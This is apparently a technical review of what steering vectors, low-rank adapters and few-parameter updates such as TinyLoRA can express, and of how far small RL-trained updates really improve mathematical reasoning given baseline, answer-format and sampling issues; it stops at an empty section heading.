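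### Why universality theorems don't remove the limits

*Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, Ryoo and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network with one hidden layer and frozen random weights can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs when only its hidden biases are trained. For any desired accuracy and any probability of success below 1, some width is enough to achieve this. The activation function must be continuous and exactly zero below some threshold, as ReLU is. Llama's smooth activation function only approaches zero, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover it.

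An ordinary trained network can approximate the target function, and a wide enough random layer will contain, by chance, a close copy of every unit in that network. The proof uses large negative biases to switch off all the other units. The layer must be very wide because close copies are rare. If a unit has ten weights and each must fall within a window one hundredth of its range, only one random unit in 10²⁰ will match. Williams and colleagues call the resulting widths "exceedingly massive" and present the theorem as an existence result.

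Their experiments needed far smaller networks. They used the same random weights in a network with 32,000 hidden units for seven image-classification tasks and trained separate biases for each task. On all but one task, accuracy was similar to that of a fully trained network of the same size, which had about 25 million trainable parameters.

In the theorem, the width can grow with the difficulty of the target, and each extra unit adds a trainable bias, but a language model's width is fixed. A vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different values. There are 2⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to answer 70,000 yes-or-no questions, so whatever the model's weights, steering vectors of this size cannot produce most of these sets of answers.

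The position of the biases also matters. The switches in the proof act on one hidden unit at a time, which would take 14,336 biases per MLP in Llama-3.1-8B. A steering vector that enters the same MLP shifts all 14,336 gate values at once, in proportions set by the gate matrix.

*The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zeng and Lee, 2023) proves an existence theorem for LoRA, starting with a purely linear network of L layers. Let E be the difference between the target matrix and the product of the frozen ones, and let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be the singular values of E, which measure the size of its independent components. If each layer has a rank-R adapter and certain matrices are invertible, the smallest possible error is σ_{RL+1}, because the ranks of different layers add up. For example, if the singular values are 5, 3 and 1, rank-one adapters on two layers can remove the first two components,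 leaving an error of 1. Adding a constant vector does not change E and can correct only the average error.

For fully connected ReLU networks, an adapter can match the target if its rank is at least the width times the target's depth divided by the frozen network's depth. Zeng and Lee tested this with a width of 16, a two-layer target and a four-layer frozen network, and the error nearly vanished at rank 8, as predicted. They trained the biases as well as the adapters. Their proof makes some biases large enough to keep every ReLU on, so that several layers act as one linear layer, whereas Williams and colleagues use biases to switch units off.

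For transformers, adapters with a rank of half the embedding size, or 2,048 at a width of 4,096, can match any target model of the same size. The proof leaves out skip connections and assumes square, invertible weight matrices, so this figure indicates the scale but is not a bound for Llama. The required rank is lower if the target is close to the base model, which is presumably the usual case in fine-tuning. All these results show that suitable adapters exist, but not that training will find them.

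### Where a fixed vector fails and an input-dependent one works

*Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* compares fixed steering vectors with a method called LoReSt in a toy network that assigns several labels to each input. LoReSt adds a vector that depends linearly on the activation. It did better than a fixed vector when the activation space was constrained or the steering task required a more complex transformation. On easy tasks, it needed more data to do as well as a fixed vector. The setup models only categorical features and includes no language models.

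In language models, a fixed vector often works on average but fails on individual inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested contrastive vectors computed from prompts written in seven different ways. All seven produced the desired effect on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of the intended one. If the later layers were linear, a vector would change every input's score by the same amount, so the reversals show that the later layers process the same vector differently depending on the input. The same dependence on the input is useful in the backdoor experiment.

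In *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*, Li, Li and Huang (2026) tested whether choosing a direction for each input works better than using a single fixed direction. In a simple version, they stored activations from answers that show the target behaviour, then steered each new input towards the average of its 64 nearest stored activations. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this raised accuracy for corrigibility and coordination more than a contrastive vector of the same length did. Neither method worked for narcissism.

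Their full method trains a small neural network f to score activations for a behaviour and adds a multiple of the gradient ∇f(h), so the direction changes with h. If f were linear, the gradient would be the same for every h. The method acts on several layers at once. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours.

| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen3-14B |
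|---|---|---|
| No steering | 52.0 | 59.8 |
| Contrastive vectors, several layers | 64.3 | 66.8 |
| BiPO, a vector trained on preferences | 59.9 | 69.5 |
| Steering Vector Fields | 87.2 | 85.1 |

On narcissism, the input-dependent method reached 90.2 percent on Llama, compared with 49.8 for the trained vector. Several of the fixed-vector scores are exactly 49.8, which is about what a model gets by always choosing the same letter when the right answers are evenly divided between A and B. If that is what happened, this is an example of the order-swapping problem. A fixed vector can favour A, but it can't favour A in one question and B in the next unless the model already represents which option fits the behaviour.

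The advantage nearly disappears in open-ended answers, which aren't scored by matching a letter. On Llama, the trained vector scored 2.82 out of 5 overall and Steering Vector Fields scored 2.86, compared with 2.20 without steering. The multiple-choice result may therefore reflect the answer format more than the behaviours. The methods also differ in how many layers they act on and how they are trained, so input dependence isn't the only possible cause of the gap.

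### Several behaviours at once

Adding two steering vectors at the same layer is equivalent to adding a single vector, v₁ + v₂. If linear readouts w₁ and w₂ measure two behaviours, a single v can change the two readouts by any chosen amounts, as long as w₁ and w₂ point along different lines. In a residual stream of width 4,096, the same holds for up to 4,096 linearly independent readouts. So one direction can, in principle, produce many behaviours that should all be present all the time.

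In practice, behaviours steered together can interfere with each other, even when the steering depends on the input. When Li and colleagues steered Llama towards both seeking wealth and showing an interest in science, the trained vector's average accuracy on the two fell to 51.6 percent, from 57.2 percent when each was steered separately. Their input-dependent method fell further, from 91.5 percent to 75.8, but was still much more accurate. For survival and short-sightedness together, the methods were almost equal, with the trained vector at 79.0 percent and the input-dependent method at 80.6.

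If each behaviour should appear only in its own context, the sum v₁ + v₂ is wrong in both contexts, because it adds the other behaviour's vector too. A linear adapter then needs a rank of at least two, unless the later layers can distinguish the contexts and suppress the unwanted vector.

### New facts

A constant vector is badly suited to storing a fact that is useful for one question and irrelevant to nearly all others. Jumle tested this by telling Qwen3.5 models something about the user, such as "My dog's name is Pepper", and measuring how the sentence changed the late-layer activations on a few follow-up messages. He stored the average change as a vector and added it back in a new conversation without the sentence. He argues that when a fact is in the context, attention computes its effect separately for each question, while a stored vector keeps only the part shared by all questions.

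For facts, the vectors did little more than make the model say the relevant word. At most 15 percent of replies used the fact correctly and coherently, compared with 96 to 98 percent when the fact was in the context. Increasing the vectors' strength didn't help. At double strength, about 82 percent of replies from both models contained loops, such as the larger model repeating "Pepper" when asked about the dog's name. With the logit lens, the fact's word ranked among the top ten only in about the last sixth of the network. The vectors also never improved accuracy on yes-or-no questions such as "Is my dog called Pepper?"

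Vectors for general preferences, such as being vegetarian, did slightly better. Coherent replies scored +1 if they suited the user's preference and −1 if they went against it. The vectors raised the average score by 0.20 for the smaller model and 0.11 for the larger one, while stating the preference in the context raised it by 0.72 and 0.81. Stronger vectors made many replies incoherent, though the number depended on which language model judged them.

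These vectors were computed from averages rather than trained, so the method may explain part of the failure. How the vector was computed made a large difference for dislikes. When Jumle stored "I can't stand jazz music" by subtracting the average activation for similar statements about other kinds of music, the vector pushed replies towards jazz. Subtracting the activation for "I'm a huge jazz fan" instead pushed replies away from it. Trained vectors can store some facts, such as which city a code name stands for in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, although the model in that case had already learned about the city.

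A single direction is poorly suited to encoding many unrelated facts, because each fact needs its own response. A matrix change that maps n inputs to n linearly independent output vectors, one for each fact, must have rank at least n. A rank-one adapter can only add different multiples of a single vector b, so later layers would have to decode each fact from the size of the multiple.

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much information adapters can store in practice by training them on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains 704 bits that a model cannot predict without memorizing them, so any bits the trained model saves when encoding a sequence must be stored in the adapter. For a model with 2.2 million parameters, the adapters stored the following numbers of bits per trained parameter.

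| What they trained | Trained parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Rank-16 LoRA, attention and MLP | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Rank-5 LoRA, MLP only | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Rank-8 LoRA, attention only | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Rank-one LoRA, attention and MLP | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| 190 vectors in front of the text | 36,000 | 0.19 |

Rank-one adapters on larger Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter. At that rate, rank-one LoRA on all seven matrices in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B would hold about 5 to 7 million bits. That would be enough for at least 150,000 random ten-digit phone numbers at 33 bits each, ignoring the space needed to match each number to its owner. A rank-one update of this kind can therefore learn many facts. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) tested made-up phone numbers and altered facts such as "Paris is in Italy"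 with ranks from 2 to 1,024, and found that the amount a LoRA can memorise grows with rank but remains finite.

Tan and colleagues didn't measure a constant steering vector, so these estimates use the rates for other methods. A vector of 4,096 numbers in Llama would hold about 250 to 300 phone numbers at the rank-one rate, or about 23 at the rate for vectors placed in front of the text. The lower figure may be the better guide because those vectors, like a constant steering vector, don't change with the input and have to act through frozen weights.

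### Which change can express which behaviour

In the table, "proved" covers both the short derivations above and the published theorems. A proof applies where the readout is linear, unless the entry mentions later layers. The conjectures extend results for prefixes, computed vectors or simpler networks.

| Behaviour | Constant vector | Rank-one adapter | Higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same leaning in every answer, such as taking risks | Yes (measured) | Yes (measured) | Yes (measured) |
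| Selecting a skill the model already has | Yes (conjectured; measured for prefixes) | Yes (conjectured) | Yes (conjectured) |
| Swapping the order of two scores | No (proved); possible if later layers contain the alternative computation (proved) | Yes (proved) | Yes (proved) |
| Acting when one condition holds | Only if later layers supply the condition (measured in the backdoor task) | Yes, in proportion to a linear score (proved) | Yes, in proportion to linear scores (proved) |
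| Acting only when two conditions both hold, if the input has no feature for the combination | No (proved) | No (proved) | Not at a single matrix (proved); possible across layers (conjectured) |
| A response in a different direction for each of several contexts | No (proved) | No (proved) | Yes, if the rank is high enough and linear scores separate the contexts (proved) |
| A new computation, such as double histogram | No (conjectured; measured for prefixes) | Yes, with adapters on the MLPs of a toy model (measured) | Yes (conjectured) |
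| Many unrelated facts | Very few (conjectured; computed vectors failed even with single facts) | 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, with adapters on every layer (measured) | Up to 3.4 bits per parameter (measured) |
| Matching any model of the same size | No (proved by counting) | No (proved by counting) | Yes, at half the embedding size and without skip connections (proved) |

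## How much mathematical reasoning can a few trained vectors unlock?

In bias-only experiments, Sinii and colleagues found that using reinforcement learning to train one constant vector per layer can raise a model's scores on competition mathematics about as much as training every weight. This is surprising because the vectors stay the same even though each problem needs different steps. How much reasoning the vectors unlock is less clear, because part of the measured gain depends on how the tests treat the untrained model.

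### Learning a vector from right and wrong answers

All the vectors start at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the base model. For each problem x it writes N answers, y₁ to y_N. Answer i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and the average of these rewards is the baseline b. The training step for the vector s at some layer follows the gradient

(1/N) Σᵢ (rᵢ − b) ∇ₛ log p(yᵢ | x).

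The last factor is the direction to move s to make answer i more probable. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, b is 0.25, so each correct answer gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If 15 of 16 are correct, the wrong answer gets −0.94 and each correct one 0.06. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every weight is zero.

Subtracting a baseline makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average direction. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so the average of ∇ₛ log p over answers drawn from the model is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by a constant baseline. Here b includes the answer's own reward, which multiplies the average gradient by 1 − 1/N without changing its direction. A later version of the experiment used RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others. This multiplies each answer's weight by N/(N − 1), or 1.07 for 16 answers.

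The vectors need a high learning rate. In the first version of the experiment, it was 5 to 1,000 times the rate for full training, depending on the model.

### From a clear gap to near parity

The first version used four models and two sets of problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 29.26 percent to 79.89 with vectors and to 86.49 with full training, so the vectors recovered 88 percent of the gain from full training. The remaining gap of 6.6 points is well beyond sampling error, because GSM8K has 1,319 test problems.

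Rank-4 LoRA on the down matrix of every layer reached 85.41 percent, recovering 98 percent. Sinii and colleagues suspected that the vectors fell short because they add the same vector at every token. The LoRA result fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because the adapter can also write in four directions per layer and has many more parameters.

The later version, presented at the EMNLP 2025 conference, claims that the vectors match full training. It uses a different training set, DeepScaleR, with about 40,000 competition problems, and averages the scores on six benchmarks: two years of AIME, AMC 2023, MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. The table gives the averages from *Think small*, the poster by Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, and the recovery calculated from those averages.

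| Model | Base | One vector per layer | Full training | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 | 107% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 100% |

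The claim holds for six of the seven models. The exception is the base version of Llama, where the vectors recovered about two thirds of a small gain.

These averages are less precise than the GSM8K scores. Each AIME contest has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and the two contests make up a third of the average. In Sinii and colleagues' later, separate study of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, full training scored 30.0 percent on one AIME contest and the vectors scored 18.9. On the other contest, full training scored 13.3 and the vectors 17.8. Two methods with nearly equal averages can therefore differ by several problems on individual contests, in both directions. The GSM8K gap and the later parity don't contradict each other, since the data, training objective and benchmarks all changed.

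Training so few numbers also reduces the amount of data sent between machines. In this kind of training, separate machines often generate the answers and need the updated weights after each step. According to the poster, sending the vectors took 0.07 seconds, compared with 5.32 seconds for the full model.

### Low-rank adapters under the same training

If constant vectors are nearly enough, a rank-one LoRA on every matrix should be enough too, since it has about 20 times as many parameters in Llama-3.1-8B. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that in reinforcement learning, LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning at small ranks, down to rank one. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the result, reports that LoRA uses about 67 percent as much compute as full fine-tuning.

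Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Tina*, trained rank-32 adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek R1's answers. Their best model averaged 50.6 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 41.2 for the starting model and 41.6 for a model that others had trained in full on the same data. Reproducing it costs about $9. Changing the rank made little difference:

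| Rank | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 47.7 | 47.9 | 48.9 | 48.5 | 47.0 |

But Wang and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, which favours lucky scores. Their headline result on AIME 2024 is a rise from 23.3 to 43.3 percent, or from 7 problems to 13, with one attempt at each. When Yin and colleagues gave the same starting model 32 attempts per problem, it averaged 32.4 percent. At that average, the score from one attempt per problem has a standard deviation of up to 8.5 points, so the starting score of 23.3 was probably unlucky, and nearly half of the 20-point rise may be noise in that score.

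*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 12 methods on the same model and reaches the opposite conclusion about very small updates. It reports an "expressivity floor" below which reasoning stops improving. The paper places rank-one adapters below this floor, along with tuning only the normalisation layers and VeRA, which freezes random LoRA matrices and trains only scaling factors. DoRA, which trains the length and direction of the weights separately, did best. The last column of the table is the plain mean of the six benchmark scores listed for each method. It is several points lower than the published average, and the table includes no explanation for the difference.

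| Method | Published average | Mean of the six scores |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| Full training | 44.9 | 38.8 |
| DoRA | 46.6 | 40.6 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| Normalisation layers only | 41.8 | 36.1 |
| VeRA | 40.7 | 34.9 |

By the recomputed means, full training gained only 2.2 points and ordinary LoRA gained nothing, so a floor is hard to measure. Limited expressivity can't explain a score below the base model's, because each of these methods can reproduce the base model by leaving it unchanged. IA³, which rescales activations with fixed factors, had a published average of 22.3, so something must have gone wrong in its training.

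The learning rate is a likely explanation. Yin and colleagues used 0.00001 for all methods in their main comparison, whereas Sinii and colleagues used rates 10 to 50 times as high for their vectors and LoRAs. But Yin and colleagues also varied the learning rate in further experiments, so it may not be the full explanation.

*Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) found that LoRA trained with GRPO was broadly stable at low rank but collapsed abruptly as the rank increased. The changes in the collapsed adapters were concentrated in relatively few directions, even though more were available. DoRA stayed stable over a wider range of settings.

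A higher rank can represent everything a lower one can, so this collapse must also come from the training process. The four studies don't establish a minimum rank for reasoning. The results with vectors are the best evidence that any such minimum is very low, because a working example with few parameters is hard to dismiss, while a failure can have many causes.

### How many tokens the training changes

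Reinforcement learning changes few of the model's word choices. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had base models write solutions and checked at each token whether the trained version ranked a different one first. In four pairs of models, the two versions' top choices differed at only 1.0 to 4.1 percent of positions. Where they differed, the trained version's top choice was almost always among the base model's top five, and ranked about second on average. According to the paper's text, it was never outside the top five, but the table gives 0.01 to 0.12 percent.

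The base model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, was 8 to 13 times as high at the changed positions as elsewhere.

This pattern suggests how a constant vector could have such a selective effect. Suppose a vector raises one token's score by 0.5. That token becomes the top-scoring one if it trailed by 0.3, but not if it trailed by 6. Adding the same vector at every position would then change the text only where the top scores are close. This is a conjecture about vectors, because Akgül and colleagues studied fully trained models and LoRAs.

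To test whether the few changes cause the higher accuracy, they let the base model write and replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed. This necessarily reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, because both models always chose their most likely token, so correcting every disagreement yields the trained model's own answer. The experiment confirms that the corrections are few, but it can't show that they matter more than some other difference between the models.

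In a more informative test, they used the trained model's choice only where the base model's entropy exceeded a threshold, which affected 1.2 to 8.3 percent of tokens. This method matched the trained model in one of the four pairs, came close in a second and improved substantially on the base model in the other two. Random substitutions didn't help.

Akgül and colleagues then trained a small adapter to imitate each trained model's token probabilities on 100 problems. Rank-32 LoRAs on the attention matrices matched the trained models on MATH-500 and GSM8K. A rank-8 LoRA on the attention output matrix alone came within a few points of the trained models on MATH-500. This smaller adapter adds a varying mixture of eight fixed directions to the residual stream in each layer.

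They call the change low-dimensional, but the rank-32 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B has about 20 million parameters, roughly 200 times as many as there would be in one vector per layer. *LoRA Without Regret* found that applying LoRA only to attention works less well than including the MLPs, so an adapter placed differently might have needed fewer parameters.

Reinforcement learning may not be necessary to find the change. Akgül and colleagues' method, ReasonMaxxer, has the base model write 20 solutions to each of 50 problems it sometimes solves. At high-entropy tokens, a LoRA then learns to favour the choices made in correct solutions and avoid those made in wrong ones. At other tokens, training keeps it close to the base model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised the average over six benchmarks from 22.9 to 46.3 percent, compared with 46.1 percent for a publicly available model trained with GRPO. Learning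 only from correct solutions gave about half the gain on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### Answer format

The most suspicious number in the table of seven models is the 0.3 percent for untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B. On GSM8K, this model scored 0.63 percent in the first version of the experiment, while Akgül and colleagues measured 56.1 percent. The weights are the same, so the difference must come from the prompt, the sampling or the way the test extracts the answer. A model that solves a problem but doesn't mark its answer in the required format gets no credit, and the first thing it can learn from reinforcement learning is to use that format.

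Akgül and colleagues also tested this base model on five of the six benchmarks in the poster. Even if the model scored zero on the sixth, its average would be 8.9 percent. Measured against these results, the vectors' gain would be at most 14.3 points instead of 22.9. This correction is rough because the two sets of tests differ in other ways.

Recovery can be more misleading than the raw gain. Suppose a model scores 0 because of its format, would score 50 with the right format, and scores 70 after full training. An update that teaches only the format recovers 71 percent of full training's gain without improving reasoning. If the base model had used the right format from the start, the same update would recover nothing. Learning the format alone doesn't explain why the vectors matched full training on Qwen2.5-1.5B, since they also had to match whatever full training added beyond the format.

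Format also affects whether training can start. If the chance of a correct answer is 0.63 percent on every problem, 16 attempts will include at least one correct answer on about 10 percent of problems, and 64 attempts on about 33 percent. The first version used 64 attempts for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 128 for the base version of Llama, and 16 for the other two.

Wang and colleagues propose that LoRA works so well here mostly because the adapter learns how to lay out an answer without changing the model's knowledge. In most of their runs, benchmark accuracy was highest around or just before the point where the format reward peaked or became unstable. But they rewarded the format explicitly, so it isn't surprising that the model learned it, and the timing doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from learning the format.

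For models that write long chains of reasoning, the test conditions can matter even more. On MATH-500, the starting model of *Tina* scored 82.6 percent in Wang and colleagues' tests, 72.0 in Yin and colleagues' and 43.6 in Akgül and colleagues'. STILL-3, a version of that model with further reinforcement learning, scored 86.4 in Wang and colleagues' tests and 53.6 in Akgül and colleagues'. The extra training therefore raised the score by 4 to 10 points, while the starting model's score varied by 39 points between tests. One possible cause of that variation is a limit on answer length, which would cut off some solutions.

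### Sampling

A model can also score higher by putting more probability on the tokens it already favours. Test scores often depend on the temperature, a number that divides the token scores before the softmax. At temperature 1, the model picks each token with the probability it assigns to it, and lower temperatures favour the likely tokens. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and at each step the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. At temperature 1, it gets all 20 steps right 12 percent of the time. At temperature 0.5, the right token's probability rises to 0.988, and the model succeeds 78 percent of the time.

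Sinii and colleagues trained at temperature 1. If the model is also tested at temperature 1, a vector that only sharpens its existing preferences will look like a large improvement in reasoning. Sinii's team later re-tested vectors at single layers with greedy decoding, which removes this advantage by always taking the most likely token. In Akgül and colleagues' comparisons on MATH-500, fully trained models still did far better than their base models under greedy decoding.

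Giving a model many attempts at each problem shows whether training helps it solve new problems or only solve the same ones more reliably. Yin and colleagues' results are mixed. On AIME 2024, full training raised average accuracy from 32.4 to 34.9 percent but reduced the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts from 76.7 to 56.7 percent. On AIME 2025, that share rose from 33.3 to 46.7 percent. Each contest has 30 problems, so the share fell by six problems in 2024 and rose by four in 2025.

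### Memorised problems

Five of the seven models in the poster are from the Qwen2.5 family, and they had the largest gains. Qwen's training data are not public, so outsiders can't check whether the test problems are in them. If they are, training might bring out memorized answers, which could take even fewer parameters than improving the reasoning.

AIME 2025 offers a partial check for memorisation because the contest took place in February 2025, after the release of both Qwen2.5 and the distilled model that Yin and colleagues used. The distilled model scored 32.4 percent on the 2024 contest and 22.2 percent on the 2025 one, perhaps because it had seen the older problems or because the newer ones were harder. But DoRA added 6.6 points on both contests, so memorised answers don't seem to explain the gain in this model. The result provides little evidence about MATH-500 or the other Qwen models.

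The smaller gains on Llama are consistent with contamination, but also with Qwen having learned more mathematics before the experiment. Mistral 7B did not improve at all with GRPO in Akgül and colleagues' tests, where its average went from 5.6 to 5.5 percent. The trained model scored only 7.6 percent on GSM8K, low enough to suspect a problem with the answer format again. ReasonMaxxer raised Mistral's MATH-500 score from 19.9 to 31.7 percent, so the model already had at least some mathematical ability that training could elicit.

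### Newer models and other subjects

Akgül and colleagues' results for Qwen3 follow the same pattern. In Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning changed the preferred token at 2.3 percent of positions. ReasonMaxxer raised the model's average score from 28.2 to 47.6 percent, while General-Reasoner, a fully trained version, reached 40.6. General-Reasoner scored below the untrained model on AMC and AIME, which again suggests a problem with the test. On the other four benchmarks, it averaged 59.2 percent, slightly ahead of ReasonMaxxer's 57.2. These experiments used LoRA of rank 32, so they extend the findings about small adapters to a newer model than Qwen2.5 but do not test constant vectors on it.

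There is little evidence outside mathematics. *Tina* includes GPQA, 198 graduate-level science questions on which the starting model scored 31.8 percent and the five main LoRA models scored 33.3 to 37.9. Scores in this range have a standard error of about 3.4 points, and the selection of checkpoints favoured the LoRA models. Wang and colleagues say that coding still needs testing. Neither they nor Sinii and colleagues tested agents, which choose actions and respond to the results over many steps.

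## Why does reinforcement learning need so few parameters?

Reinforcement learning probably needs so few parameters because it changes only what affects the reward, whereas supervised training also fits the wording of the example solutions. In the most extreme case, Morris and colleagues trained 13 numbers in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and report 91 percent accuracy on GSM8K. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to do as well. However, the model's score before training is uncertain, so it is unclear how much the 13 numbers improved it.

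### How TinyLoRA spreads 13 numbers over 196 matrices

TinyLoRA starts from the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix, W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are output directions, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly W stretches each input direction. TinyLoRA keeps only the r largest singular values and their directions, with r = 2 in the main experiments, and freezes them. It then adds

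ΔW = U Σ (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u) Vᵀ,

where each P is an r × r matrix of random numbers, also frozen. Training changes only v₁ to v_u.

For example, suppose there is a single trained number, v₁ = 0.1, the singular values are 20 and 10, and P₁ has rows (0.5, −1) and (2, 0.3). If an input has components of 3 and 1 along the two input directions, P₁ turns (3, 1) into (0.5, 6.3). Multiplying each component by v₁ and its singular value gives (1, 6.3), so the update adds 1 times the first output direction and 6.3 times the second.

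Every matrix has its own directions and its own random P's, but all of them can share the same trained numbers. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven weight matrices each, so thirteen shared numbers set the four entries of 196 different 2 × 2 matrices. The updates to 56 of the weight matrices write to the residual stream, each along two fixed directions and in amounts that depend on the input. The updates to the other 140 change queries, keys, values and the inside of the MLPs. Even a single trained number, which moves the weights along one direction in the space of all the weights, would change the stream along many directions.

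In tests on 3-billion-parameter models, r = 2 worked slightly better than r = 1, and larger values did worse. For a fixed total number of trainable parameters, giving each matrix one parameter of its own worked better than having many matrices share several.

### The missing baseline

With 13 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 91 percent on GSM8K, while supervised training reached 83 percent. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95 and 84 percent. On six mathematics benchmarks, full training raised the reported average from 40.3 to 55.2. Training 13 parameters raised it to 50.1, which is 66 percent of the gain from full training, and training 196 raised it to 53.2, which is 87 percent.

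Morris and colleagues report the untrained 7B model's GSM8K score as 76 percent in the text and 88.2 percent in a table. If 76 is right, reinforcement learning on 13 parameters and supervised training both raised the score. If 88.2 is right, reinforcement learning raised it by about 3 points and supervised training lowered it by 5. *LoRA but with Only 13 Parameters??*, a review in the newsletter The Weekly Kaitchup, uses the higher figure and calls the experiments "interesting but incomplete".

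The higher figure seems to belong to the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. Morris and colleagues list it for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the version that Qwen's developers trained further to follow instructions. But Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, had already published the same GSM8K score for the base version, along with the same starting average of 40.3 and full-training average of 55.2.

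Two other works help show what the untrained models can do. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) comes from the models' developers. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) reports results from training TinyLoRA adapters on ten models with the team's own implementation. The table lists scores for Qwen2.5-7B before any further training. "Sampled" scores are at temperature 1. The averages in Kulkarni and colleagues' rows are plain means of their six benchmark scores.

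| Version of the model | Source | GSM8K | Six-benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled Instruct | Morris and colleagues | 76 or 88.2 | 40.3 |
| Base, greedy | Zeng and colleagues | 88.2 | 40.3 |
| Base, greedy | Kulkarni and colleagues | 88.0 | 40.6 |
| Base, sampled | Kulkarni and colleagues | 64.9 | 28.1 |
| Instruct, greedy | Kulkarni and colleagues | 91.7 | 51.4 |
| Instruct, sampled | Kulkarni and colleagues | 90.9 | 48.4 |
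| Instruct | *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* | 91.6 | not given |

If Morris and colleagues trained the Instruct model, as their label indicates, training 13 parameters may not have improved it. The untrained Instruct model already scores about 91 percent on GSM8K and averages 48 to 51 on the six benchmarks. Only the 95 percent they reached with 120 parameters is clearly above the untrained GSM8K score. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained this model with GRPO, up to 16 parameters raised its GSM8K score by at most 0.4 points. There was little left to gain, because Qwen's developers had already used GRPO on it.

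If Morris and colleagues trained the base model and mislabelled it, the 9.8-point gain they report with 13 parameters is real, but other researchers may get a smaller one. In Kulkarni and colleagues' tests, GRPO with 16 parameters raised the base model's greedy average by 5.5 points, from 40.6 to 46.1. The settings differed, and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may have lowered the scores.

The 8-point gap between reinforcement learning and supervised training is far too large to be sampling error, and it is the same whatever the untrained model scored. But how to interpret the gap depends on that score. If it was about 91 percent, we need to explain why supervised training with 13 parameters made the model worse. Nobody seems to have repeated the supervised half of the experiment. Kulkarni and colleagues compared GRPO only with another way of optimising the same reward.

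### Less random choices

Most of the gain from a very small adapter on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B comes from making the model's choices less random. Training 16 parameters with GRPO raised the GSM8K score by 14.8 points with sampling but by only 0.7 with greedy decoding. Across the six benchmarks, the trained model averaged 38.3 with sampling, below the untrained model's 40.6 with greedy decoding.

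It isn't surprising that a few numbers can do this. Lowering the temperature changes a single number and has a similar effect.

Larger updates improve accuracy more. On MATH-500, the untrained base model scored 43.5 percent when sampled and 64.0 percent with greedy decoding. GRPO raised the sampled score by 6.9 points with 4 parameters and by 16.9 points with 256. A rank-32 LoRA with 81 million parameters raised it by 28.5 points to 72.0 percent, well above the base model's greedy score. The 4-parameter update therefore achieved 24 percent of the LoRA's gain, and the 256-parameter update achieved 59 percent.

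Reinforcement learning makes the model's choices less random, which also helps to explain why supervised training does worse at this size. Suppose the example solutions continue at some step with one token 70 percent of the time and another 30 percent, and the first leads this model to the right answer more often. Supervised training minimizes its loss by matching those percentages, while reinforcement learning keeps raising the reward by moving the first token's probability towards 100 percent. But this can't explain much in the Instruct model, because its sampled and greedy GSM8K scores differ by less than a point.

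Some failures are equally simple to fix. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored only 41.5 percent on GSM8K, and many of its answers ended in a repetition loop. Kulkarni and colleagues raised the score to 68.8 percent by training two parameters, partly because this stopped the loop. They used Bayesian optimisation, which tries settings, measures the share of problems solved with each, and uses the results to choose the next one. GRPO trains on sampled answers, so it couldn't target greedy decoding directly, and it gained only 3.0 points with two parameters.

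### The information argument

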